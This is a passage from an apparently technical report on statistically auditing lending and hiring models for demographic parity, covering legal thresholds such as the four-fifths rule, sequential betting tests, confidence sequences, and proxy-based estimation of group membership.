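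Ratios are hard to estimate when approvals are rare. Auditors usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose variance is approximately

(1 − p1)/(n1 p1) + (1 − p0)/(n0 p0).

When the rates are low, each term is close to one divided by the expected number of approvals in that group. The ratio's precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many approvals the auditor sees. With 1,000 labels from each group in the 3% and 2% example, the auditor expects 30 and 20 approvals. A typical 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.38 to 1.17, which is consistent with either a severe disparity or a slight advantage for the second group. The interval for the difference would run from −0.004 to 0.024, so the same labels easily show that the gap is within 0.05.

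With this variance, the formula gives a much larger n when approval rates are low. To show that a ratio of two-thirds is below 0.80, with a 5% error rate and 80% power, an auditor needs about 800 labels if the approval rates are 60% and 40%, but about 30,000 if they are 3% and 2%.

### Where legal thresholds come from

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines apply to hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, so they wouldn't cover the lender's loans. In the EEOC's 2024 text, agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Larger differences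 may not count if they are based on small numbers and aren't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies described the 0.80 rule as a rule of thumb for directing enforcement towards serious discrepancies, and wrote that it was not meant as a legal definition. Some technical papers still treat 0.80 as a simple pass mark. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for instance, describes the rule as the dominant legal test for adverse impact.

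The examples in the *Questions & Answers* show how much judgement remains. In one, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and the selection rates are 96% and 90%. The ratio passes easily, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because the figures came from large nationwide statistics and the difference mattered in practice. In another, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but the agencies would not act on it because Black applicants would have had the higher rate if the employer had hired one more of them in place of a white applicant.

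The agencies chose a rule of thumb over a significance test because such tests rarely confirm even a large real difference in a small sample. Significance tests do have that weakness, but the observed ratio is just as noisy. If a model approves half of each group, the ratio in an audit with 100 labels will fall below 0.80 about a quarter of the time. In 2023 the EEOC repeated, for AI hiring tools, that meeting the four-fifths rule does not by itself show that a tool is lawful, according to Byte Back's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Assessing AI Employment Tools Under Title VII* (2023).

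New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, also relies on ratios. The city's 2023 rules require auditors to report an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Employers have to publish these ratios, but the rules set no minimum, so an employer can't fail the audit because of a low ratio.

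### Federal policy since April 2025

The Guidelines are part of the law on disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

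In June 2026, the Justice Department released the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional but acknowledges that they were still in effect. On its reading, unequal effects matter only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. A measured gap could still matter in court, because statistical evidence would remain admissible as one factor in proving intent.

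Several agencies have since changed their own rules. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did something similar in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

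By October 2026, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule may therefore soon lose its official status in employment, but disparate-impact liability is also in the statute, which an agency can't repeal. Crowell & Moring note that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable. A disparate-impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, and the ruling could affect employment law more widely.

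The statute sets no numerical threshold. Under the 1991 amendments, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A gap above some threshold can help show disparate impact, but it can't settle whether the practice is justified or whether the employer refused such an alternative.

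### Arguments for and against a fixed tolerance

When τ is fixed in advance, neither side can choose the limit after seeing the result, and companies know what they have to achieve. The auditor can also calculate a budget, because the label counts above all require a value for τ.

There is also a good argument for setting the tolerance above zero. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses as its gap shrinks. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap increased squared error only about a quarter as much as removing all of it. These models predict quantities, not yes-or-no decisions, and the result doesn't identify any particular tolerance. The 0.05 that appears in several papers seems to be a convention among researchers.

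The main objection is that the same gap can mean different things in different places. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated cities where decisions were fair but varied with legitimate differences between neighbourhoods. An audit that ignored these differences flagged 11% of the fair cities with a sample of 400, 16% with 800 and 21% with 1,600. An audit that modelled them correctly flagged about 5% at every sample size. A larger sample therefore produces more false accusations when the standard is wrong. The paper recommends that auditors state which variation they treat as legitimate and report how the verdict changes under slightly different assumptions.

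The Office of Legal Counsel objects instead that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. A strict threshold carries this risk, because the quickest way to close a gap is to set separate cut-offs for the two groups. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. She argues that the legal question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. This defence is stronger when a gap beyond the threshold leads to questions about the tool than when the gap alone decides the case. The Office's objection is also somewhat weaker when the tool itself is examined, since an employer can keep a useful one.

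Any single threshold also gives opposite verdicts on nearly equal gaps, such as 0.049 and 0.051 when the threshold is 0.05. A regulator can avoid this by adding a margin, as Das and colleagues do. Suppose the auditor has to pass models with gaps up to 0.05 and fail those with gaps of 0.10 or more. If they fail every model with an estimated gap above 0.075, about 4,300 labels are enough to keep both error rates below 5%, whatever the true gap is.

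## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The lender's auditor planned for 2,400 labels because they expected a gap of 0.10. If the true gap is 0.20, a few hundred labels would be enough to show the violation, and the auditor would like to stop there. But the fixed-sample formula is valid for only one test, at a sample size chosen in advance.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a model approves both groups at the same rate, and the auditor queries one random applicant from each group at a time. Pairs in which both applicants get the same decision give no evidence about which group the model favours. In each of the other pairs, the approved applicant is equally likely to come from either group, as in a fair coin toss. With nine such pairs, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference if at least eight of the approved applicants come from the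 same group, which has a probability of 20/512, or 3.9%.

Suppose the auditor runs the test after every informative pair and stops at the first significant result. Six out of six is already significant, and a false alarm of this kind has probability 2/64, or 3.1%. At nine pairs, eight out of nine is also significant. This adds the sequences whose one exception came among the first six pairs, with probability 12/512, or 2.3%. The probability of a false alarm by the ninth pair is therefore 5.5%, although each test alone has a false-alarm rate below 5%.

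The false-alarm rate keeps rising as data accumulate. It is 10.7% after 20 pairs, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100, according to figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969 and Ludbrook (2003) reproduces in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. With unlimited data it can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015). *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports the same trend in 10,000 simulated comparisons of two groups that both had a rate of 10%. Each time the sample grows tenfold, most of the labels are new, so there is another, almost independent chance of a false alarm.

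An auditor who plans the checks in advance can use a stricter threshold at each one. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. This approach doesn't help an auditor who wants the option to stop after any label, or who may get a larger budget later.

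### Betting against the model

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give the auditor that freedom by turning the audit into a series of bets. In each round, the auditor queries one random applicant from each group. As with bias probes, let D be the decision in group 1 minus the decision in group 0, which averages Δ. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1 before seeing the two labels. A positive bet wins if the model favours group 1. After round t, the wealth is

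K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t D_t).

When the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, the auditor declares that the model treats the groups unequally. The table shows ten rounds with the lender's model, once with a constant bet of 0.2 and once with 0.5.

| Round | Group 1 | Group 0 | D | Wealth, bet 0.2 | Wealth, bet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Refuse | +1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Approve | Approve | 0 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
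| 3 | Refuse | Approve | −1 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Approve | Refuse | +1 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 6 | Approve | Approve | 0 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 7 | Approve | Refuse | +1 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| 8 | Refuse | Approve | −1 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 9 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 10 | Approve | Approve | 0 | 1.11 | 0.84 |

These rounds contain exactly 60% approvals in group 1 and 50% in group 0. The smaller bet gains 11%, and if the pattern continued, the wealth would reach 20 after about 300 rounds, or 600 labels. The larger bet loses money even though its direction is correct, because one loss cancels more than one win. The bet with the fastest long-run growth is roughly Δ divided by the probability that the two decisions differ, here 0.10/0.50 = 0.2.

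If the model is fair, D averages zero whatever happened before, so the expected wealth after each round equals the wealth before it. No rule for stopping can change this. Suppose the auditor stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after some large number of rounds if it never does. The expected wealth at that point is still 1. Wealth can't be negative, so the audits that reached 1/α contribute at least (1/α) × Pr(wealth reaches 1/α) to this average. Therefore

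1 ≥ (1/α) × Pr(wealth reaches 1/α),

and the probability is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however many rounds the auditor allows. The argument requires only that the auditor fixes each bet before seeing that round's labels.

The auditor can therefore learn the bet during the audit. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm called Online Newton Step, which starts at zero, adjusts the bet after each round and keeps it between −1/2 and 1/2. They prove that the expected number of rounds before a violation comes to light is at most of order

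(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)).

No test can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm of 1/Δ². The constants in the proof are much too large for planning, since they give about 100,000 rounds for the lender.

### Betting with a tolerance

The regulator allows a gap of up to τ, so the auditor has to bet that the gap is larger than that. Chugg and colleagues split the auditor's capital between two games, one for each direction, with payoffs

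1 + λ(D − τ) and 1 + λ(−D − τ).

Each game starts with a wealth of 1, and the auditor declares a violation when the wealth in either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 for α = 0.05. The expected number of rounds now grows roughly as 1/(|Δ| − τ)².

The published version mistakenly lets λ become negative here. If a model has no gap, D − 0.05 averages −0.05, so negative bets would make the wealth grow and the auditor would eventually accuse the model falsely. Replacing negative bets with zero fixes this. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of payoff and restricts the bets to between 0 and 1/(1 + τ), which restores the guarantee.

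For the lender, the best bet is about 0.1, and the wealth typically reaches 40 after about 1,460 rounds, or 2,900 labels. An auditor who bets this way with a hard limit of 2,400 labels would catch the lender only about half of the time, compared with 80% for a single planned test. The detection rate is lower because the auditor is allowed to stop at any time. If the model approved 70% of group 1, making the gap 0.20, the same bet would typically end the audit after about 580 labels, while a single test planned for a gap of 0.10 would still use all 2,400.

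To clear a model, the auditor can bet in the opposite direction. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) track the evidence for failing a model separately from the evidence for passing it. They search for subgroups where a model performs badly, but the idea also works for parity. The auditor plays two games, with payoffs 1 + λ(τ − D) and 1 + λ(τ + D), using only positive bets, and declares parity once the wealth in each game has reached 1/α. If a model approves half of each group, either game alone typically takes about 2,400 labels to reach 1/α, and reaching it in both takes longer.

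### When the model or the sampling changes

The betting rule stays the same if the company updates its model during the audit. As long as the gap is zero in every round, the expected wealth can't grow, even if both approval rates drift. If a gap appears after round m and stays above some minimum, the expected stopping time is at most of order m plus the number of rounds usually needed to detect a gap of that minimum size. Chugg and colleagues give no such guarantee for a gap that appears and then disappears.

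The conclusion is also weaker when the model changes. A declared violation then means that the gap was too large in at least some rounds, which is little evidence about the current model. *Correcting Split Selection* distinguishes between having no gap at any time and having no gap on average. A model that favours group 1 for a month and group 0 for the next satisfies only the second, so the regulator should decide beforehand which claim matters.

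Auditors sometimes have to use data that someone collected for another purpose. If they know how likely each applicant was to enter the data, they can use inverse-probability weighting, with a weight ω equal to the applicant's share of the population divided by the sampling probability. The payoff becomes

1 + λL(ω₁y₁ − ω₀y₀),

where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and L is at most 1/(2ω) for the largest possible weight, which keeps the wealth from becoming negative. The sampling probabilities can change from round to round, so an auditor can combine this method with active sampling. Large weights are expensive, though. The bound on the stopping time grows as 1/L², so if the largest weight is 2, L is 1/4 and the bound is about 16 times as high. If the auditor knows the population shares only approximately, they can shrink the payoff to allow for the largest possible error, which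 slows the audit further.

With more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues test each group against the next one in a list. Ten groups need nine games, and the limit in each rises to 9/α, or 180. The order of the list can greatly affect how long the test takes. If the approval rates rise from 50% to 60% in nine equal steps, neighbouring groups differ by only about 1.1 percentage points, and finding a difference takes about 80 times as long as comparing the first group with the last. Every neighbouring gap can also be within the tolerance τ when the total gap is above it, so an auditor with a non-zero τ should compare every pair of groups.

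### How betting performed in experiments

Chugg and colleagues tested their method on credit defaults, US census records and synthetic health-insurance data. They measured equal opportunity instead of parity, but the test is the same once the auditor has selected the people equal opportunity covers. The gaps were about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06, respectively. (The census figure is from the appendix. The main text gives 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two rates.) To measure false alarms, they made each model fair by raising the predictions for the group with the lower average.

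The researchers compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group memberships to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. One version ran an ordinary test after every batch of labels, and in some settings it wrongly flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. The other halved the permitted error rate after each batch. It gave fewer false alarms but usually took longer than betting to detect an unfair model. Betting stayed within the chosen error rate throughout, including when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds and when they sampled people unevenly from four regions.

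These results make a good case against unplanned checking, but they don't show that betting is the fastest valid method. Halving the error rate after every batch is a severe correction. With an overall limit of 5%, the test after the fifth batch has to be significant at about 0.16%. Planned checks with a constant threshold, like McPherson's, would be a stronger baseline.

### Intervals that hold at every budget

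An auditor may prefer an interval to a verdict. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each possible stopping point, that satisfies

Pr(Δ is in every interval) ≥ 1 − α.

To build a confidence interval from bets, the auditor plays a separate game for each possible gap c, with payoff 1 + λ(D − c), and discards c once the wealth in that game reaches 1/α. The game for the true gap is fair, so by Ville's inequality the auditor discards the true gap with probability at most α. The remaining values form the interval.

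There is also a simple formula. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive an interval for averages that applies directly to the average of D after t pairs:

Δ̂ ± 1.7 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t).

| Labels (n = 2t) | 95% margin for one planned look | 95% margin valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.097 | 0.285 |
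| 1,600 | 0.049 | 0.145 |
| 6,400 | 0.024 | 0.074 |
| 25,600 | 0.012 | 0.037 |

The right-hand margin is about three times as wide, partly because the formula ignores the variance of the labels. An auditor using this formula would need about 14,000 labels to show that the lender's gap exceeds 0.05. Howard and colleagues recommend it only where simplicity is vital. Their better intervals are at most twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a huge range of sample sizes. Even so, an interval twice as wide can require four times as many labels.

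Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, construct exact sequences for the difference between two rates. Before each new pair, the auditor estimates both approval rates from the earlier pairs. They then find the closest pair of rates with gap c and multiply their wealth by

Pr(new labels, estimated rates) / Pr(new labels, closest rates with gap c).

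Suppose the estimates are 60% and 50%, and c is 0.05. The closest rates are then about 57.5% and 52.5%. The wealth is multiplied by 1.098 if the model approves only the person from group 1, and by 0.896 if it approves only the person from group 0. A bet of 0.1 gives almost the same factors, 1.095 and 0.895, so the two methods are nearly equivalent here. Turner and Grünwald's method also works for the ratio of the two rates, so it suits a threshold like four-fifths.

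The auditor can read a verdict of violation or parity from a confidence sequence just as from an ordinary 90% interval, but the verdict is valid whenever the auditor stops. More generally, as *Universal Inference* (2019) explains, an auditor can reject any set of values once the interval contains none of them. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested for one after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while tests designed for continuous checking kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

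### Likelihood ratios with two boundaries

Pitsiorlas and colleagues developed their method specifically for parity with a tolerance. Let s1 and s0 be the numbers of approvals among n1 and n0 labels. The likelihood of the labels, if the true rates are p1 and p0, is

L(p1, p0) = p1^s1 (1 − p1)^(n1 − s1) × p0^s0 (1 − p0)^(n0 − s0).

After each label, the auditor calculates the generalised likelihood ratio

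Λ = ln( highest L with |p1 − p0| > τ / highest L with |p1 − p0| ≤ τ ).

If the observed gap exceeds τ, the numerator uses the observed rates and the denominator uses the best-fitting rates with a gap of exactly τ, so Λ is positive. If the observed gap is below τ, the two sets of rates swap places and Λ is negative. The auditor declares a violation when Λ rises to ln((1 − β)/α) and parity when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, these boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56.

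In large samples, Λ is approximately the squared distance between the observed gap and τ, divided by twice the squared standard error. The auditor therefore declares a violation when the observed gap is about 2.35 standard errors above τ, and parity when it is about 1.77 below. With repeated checks, the observed gap will eventually cross any such fixed multiple by chance. Turner and Grünwald avoid this by estimating the rates before seeing the next labels, whereas Λ uses the rates that best fit the labels already seen. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took the boundaries from Abraham Wald's test, which compares two exactly specified hypotheses. They use these boundaries as practical thresholds and claim no exact error guarantee.

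The risk of a false alarm is greatest at the start. If the first six labels are three approvals in group 1 and three refusals in group 0, Λ is already 3.9 and the auditor declares a violation. A model that approves half of each group produces such a split, in one direction or the other, in 3.1% of samples with three people from each group. In the betting method, wealth can't exceed 3.4 after three rounds if each bet is at most 1/2. Requiring a minimum sample size before the first check would probably remove the worst of these false alarms.

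The experiments used the Adult data and the American Community Survey (ACS) for California, with income models like those described earlier but trained without a parity constraint. The tolerance was again 0.05, and each audit could make up to 4,000 queries. The table gives averages over 20 audits per model. The last column is the share of audits that correctly found a violation from decisions alone.

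| Model | True gap | Queries, decisions only | Queries, scores | Queries, logits | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, base | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 | 100% |
| Adult, crudely trained | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 | 100% |
| ACS, base | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 75% |
| ACS, crudely trained | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 | 70% |

The remaining ACS audits were all inconclusive. For the ACS base model, 5 of the 20 audits were inconclusive, and each used all 4,000 queries. The 15 successful audits averaged about 1,800 queries.

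If the number of queries needed grows as 1/(|Δ| − τ)², the ACS base model should need about 8 times as many as the Adult one, because its gap is 0.042 from the tolerance and the Adult model's is 0.122. The actual ratio was 12. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels' variance, which the rule leaves out. More people in the ACS data earn over $50,000, so a model's approval rates there should be closer to 50%, where the variance is highest. The limit of 4,000 queries lowers the ratio, since it cuts off the longest ACS audits.

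Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare their method with an audit that always uses 4,000 labels and decides by the observed gap. That audit was right in all 20 runs for three of the four models and in 19 for the crudely trained ACS model. On Adult, where the gap is 0.17, a single test with an equal split and 80% power would need at most about 420 labels, so the 95% saving from using 191 queries instead of 4,000 overstates the method's benefit. For the ACS base model, the same formula gives at most about 3,500 labels, so an average of 2,349 queries with 75% success is a modest improvement. The method's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the gap beforehand.

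The test also wrongly flagged the crudely trained ACS model as unfair in two of 20 audits of equal opportunity, although the model's gap by that measure was only 0.0085. Two out of 20 is compatible with a true error rate of 5%, so the experiments are too small to show whether the boundaries keep their nominal error rates.

### What scores and logits add

A logit is the number a classifier calculates just before converting it to a probability. On the ACS base model, an audit that could see logits needed an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349, while seeing probabilities barely helped. But the logit audit measures the difference between the groups' average logits rather than the parity gap. Suppose a model approves half of each group, with logits of +4 for approved people and −1 for rejected people in group 1, and +1 and −1 in group 0. The average logits are 1.5 and 0, but the parity gap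 is zero.

No single difference in logits corresponds to a gap of 0.05 in approval rates, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues set a separate threshold for the logit audits. If that threshold is strict, violations would be found quickly but compliance would be hard to show. The equal-opportunity results are consistent with a strict threshold. On the two ACS models that met the tolerance, audits of decisions usually ended in acceptance, with averages of 2,711 and 1,257 queries. Most logit audits of those models were inconclusive, with averages of 3,329 and 2,829 queries. The 708 queries are therefore weak evidence that logits reduce the number of queries a parity audit needs.

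### When the budget runs out

An auditor who bet that the model was unfair, or that its gap exceeded the tolerance, can't declare parity just because their wealth stayed low. They can report that they did not show a violation, and how strong the evidence for one was. If the highest wealth in a single game was 10, a compliant model had at most a 10% chance of ever producing that much. If the regulator later pays for more labels, the auditor can continue from the current wealth without any correction.

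Chugg and colleagues also offer a final randomised check. The auditor draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and declares a violation if the wealth is at least U/α. With a final wealth of 10 and α = 0.05, the auditor would declare a violation half the time. The overall false-alarm rate stays at or below α, but the auditor can use the check only once and shouldn't use it if more labels may follow. A regulator might also find it hard to defend a fine that depended on a random number.

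With a confidence sequence, the auditor always has an interval to report. If the last interval runs from 0.02 to 0.13, they can state with 95% confidence that the model favours group 1 and that the gap is at most 0.13, though they can't say whether it exceeds 0.05. After an early stop, the interval is also safer to publish than the observed gap, because an auditor who stops when the gap looks large will overestimate it on average. In the six-label example, the observed gap is 1.

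If an audit that uses the likelihood ratio ends without a verdict, the auditor can report only "inconclusive". Even when it ends with a verdict, they can't attach a proven error rate to it. A finding of parity is weaker still, because β = 0.2 means that the test is designed to allow up to a fifth of violations to be missed. An auditor who expects a dispute could use the likelihood ratio to decide when to stop and a confidence sequence on the same labels to support the verdict.

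## Errors that a larger budget does not remove

A confidence sequence is valid whenever the auditor stops, but it accounts only for random error from sampling inputs. It assumes that the audit pool resembles the lender's applicants, that the auditor knows each person's group, and that the answers come from the model as the lender uses it. If any of these assumptions is wrong, extra labels bring the estimates closer to the wrong number.

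Let B be the bias, meaning the number on which the estimates centre minus the true gap. The average squared error is then

B² + Var(Δ̂).

For the lender, the second term is 0.98/n, which shrinks as the budget grows, while the first stays the same. The table assumes that B is −0.03, so the estimates centre on 0.07 instead of 0.10. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

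| Labels (n) | Typical error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.103 | −0.124 to 0.264 | 94% |
| 400 | 0.058 | −0.027 to 0.167 | 91% |
| 1,600 | 0.039 | 0.021 to 0.119 | 77% |
| 6,400 | 0.032 | 0.046 to 0.094 | 32% |
| 25,600 | 0.031 | 0.058 to 0.082 | 0.2% |

With 100 labels the bias hardly matters, but above about 1,090 labels it is larger than the standard error. At 1,600 labels, halving the bias would reduce the typical error to 0.029, a larger reduction than the auditor would get from four times as many labels. The bias can also reverse a verdict. A model with a true gap of 0.07 would appear to have a gap of 0.04 and would pass a large enough audit almost every time.

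Not every bias behaves like this. The upward bias of the absolute gap, for example, shrinks as the sample grows.

### When the pool differs from the applicants

Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of high-income applicants and 40% of low-income applicants in both groups. Half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 have high incomes, so the groups' approval rates are 60% and 50%. If 32.5% of the group 0 members in the auditor's pool have high incomes, instead of 25%, that group's approval rate in the pool rises to 53% and the estimated gap falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

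In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of bias can grow linearly with the distance between the two populations. They measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. In their construction, the model ignores group membership for ordinary applicants, but among applicants with a certain flag it approves only those in group 1. Nobody in the real population has the flag, so the true gap is zero. If a share *a* of the auditor's pool has it, the distance and the measured gap both equal *a*.

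The theorem shows that an error of this size is possible, but it doesn't set a maximum. In the lender's case, the pool misrepresents 7.5% of a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, so the two populations are only 0.015 apart, but the bias is 0.03, twice that distance.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and audited it with data from other American states. The true gap between men and women was 0.01, and the average error in estimating it was about 0.13. The true gap seems low, since the neural networks that Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained on Californian data for the same task mostly had gaps of about 0.09. The error might be smaller for those networks, but an auditor can't assume that one state's population is a good substitute for another's.

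If the auditor knows how the real applicants differ from the pool, they can reweight the labels. Let rk be the share of a group's labels that come from applicants of kind k, and tk the share of that kind among the group's real applicants. Each label gets the weight tk/rk, and the group then needs roughly

Σ tk²/rk

times as many labels for the same precision. For the lender's group 0, this is 0.25²/0.325 + 0.75²/0.675, or about 1.03, so the correction costs almost nothing. If 80% of the labels came from high-income people, the factor would be 2.9. An auditor who spots the mismatch before buying labels can avoid most of this cost by querying each kind of applicant in the right proportion.

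Reweighting corrects only for characteristics that the auditor has recorded and whose real shares the auditor knows. It can't correct for kinds of applicant that are missing from the pool altogether. In that case, Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to the sampled population.

P2NIA avoids the mismatch by having the company supply the data. The auditor specifies the number of records and the groups to compare. The company runs its model on its own records, then either adds random noise to each record or generates artificial records that preserve the relationship between group and decision. The auditor computes the gap from the released dataset without querying the model. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the probability of any particular release.

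In tests on two income datasets, the artificial records gave much more accurate estimates than a black-box audit. But the auditor in that comparison treated every age and every occupation as equally common, and anyone with census data could do better. The main results also used a privacy setting under which one person's record can change a probability by a factor of about 22,000, and accuracy fell under stricter settings. The larger problem is that a company could hide a gap by changing the decisions or leaving out some applicants before releasing the data.

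### When the auditor has to guess group membership

American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except on mortgage applications. Companies that are allowed to ask often get few answers. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's U.S. members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. When LinkedIn tried to correct for who chose to answer, it got the direction of disparities right but had trouble calibrating their size.

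The usual substitute for recorded race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of people with the person's surname, then updates those probabilities using the share of each racial group that lives in the person's area. An American regulator relied on BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

The simplest kind of mistake makes the gap look smaller. Let u be the share of people assigned to group 1 who really belong to group 0, and v the share of people assigned to group 0 who really belong to group 1. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions within each true group, the apparent approval rates are

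(1 − u)p1 + u p0 and (1 − v)p0 + v p1.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

apparent gap = (1 − u − v)Δ.

Suppose the auditor guesses correctly for 90% of each group in the lender's file of 1,000. They assign 740 people to group 1, of whom 20 don't belong there, and 260 to group 0, of whom 80 don't. So u is 0.03, v is 0.31, and the gap of 0.10 appears as 0.067. The gap shrinks by a third mainly because people wrongly moved out of the large group make up so much of the small one. An auditor who knows u and v can correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − u − v, but then needs about 2.3 times as many labels for the same margin of error.

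In practice, mistakes in guessing people's group are often related to the decision. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) linked North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is on record, to typical car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and gender. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Random mistakes at the observed rates would have reduced this difference to $1.71, but using guessed race increased it to $3.42. The guesses tended to assign people to the largest group in their area, and premiums also depended on the area. The link between mistakes and premiums was probably stronger than in most audits, because the researchers held the driver's record, credit and car constant.

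*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives two small examples of how this happens. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group 1 and 30 from group 0, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The first lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The second approves 70% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the low-income one. The table compares three ways of using neighbourhood as a proxy for group.

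| Method | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Assign everyone to the neighbourhood's majority | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Weight everyone by the probability of each group | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Report every gap consistent with the data | 0.40 | −0.14 to 0.94 |

With weighting, each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group 1 and 0.3 of a member of group 0. This gives the correct gap for the first lender because its decisions don't depend on group within a neighbourhood. It gives the wrong gap for the second lender, which favours group 0 there. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups exaggerated racial gaps while weighting understated them.

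Weighting is unbiased when the information used to predict a person's group includes all of the model's inputs, because people with identical inputs then have the same chance of approval whatever their group. A black-box auditor has to know the inputs to send them to the model, so they could predict group membership from the whole application instead of just a name and address. They would still need accurate probabilities, and estimating those requires data that records both the inputs and people's real groups.

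Without such data, it's safer to report a range. In the second lender's high-income neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 applicants belong to group 1 and 30 to group 0, and the lender approves 73. At most 30 of those approvals can go to group 0, so group 1 has between 43 and 70. In the low-income neighbourhood, group 1 has between 0 and 27. Group 1 therefore has between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals overall and group 0 has the rest, which gives the range in the table.

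Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the range of possible gaps cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, even with unlimited data. The range shrinks to a single value if the available information perfectly predicts either the group or the decision. They applied the method to about 15,000 mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide and included zero. Sampling error added little to their width, so more applications would hardly have narrowed them.

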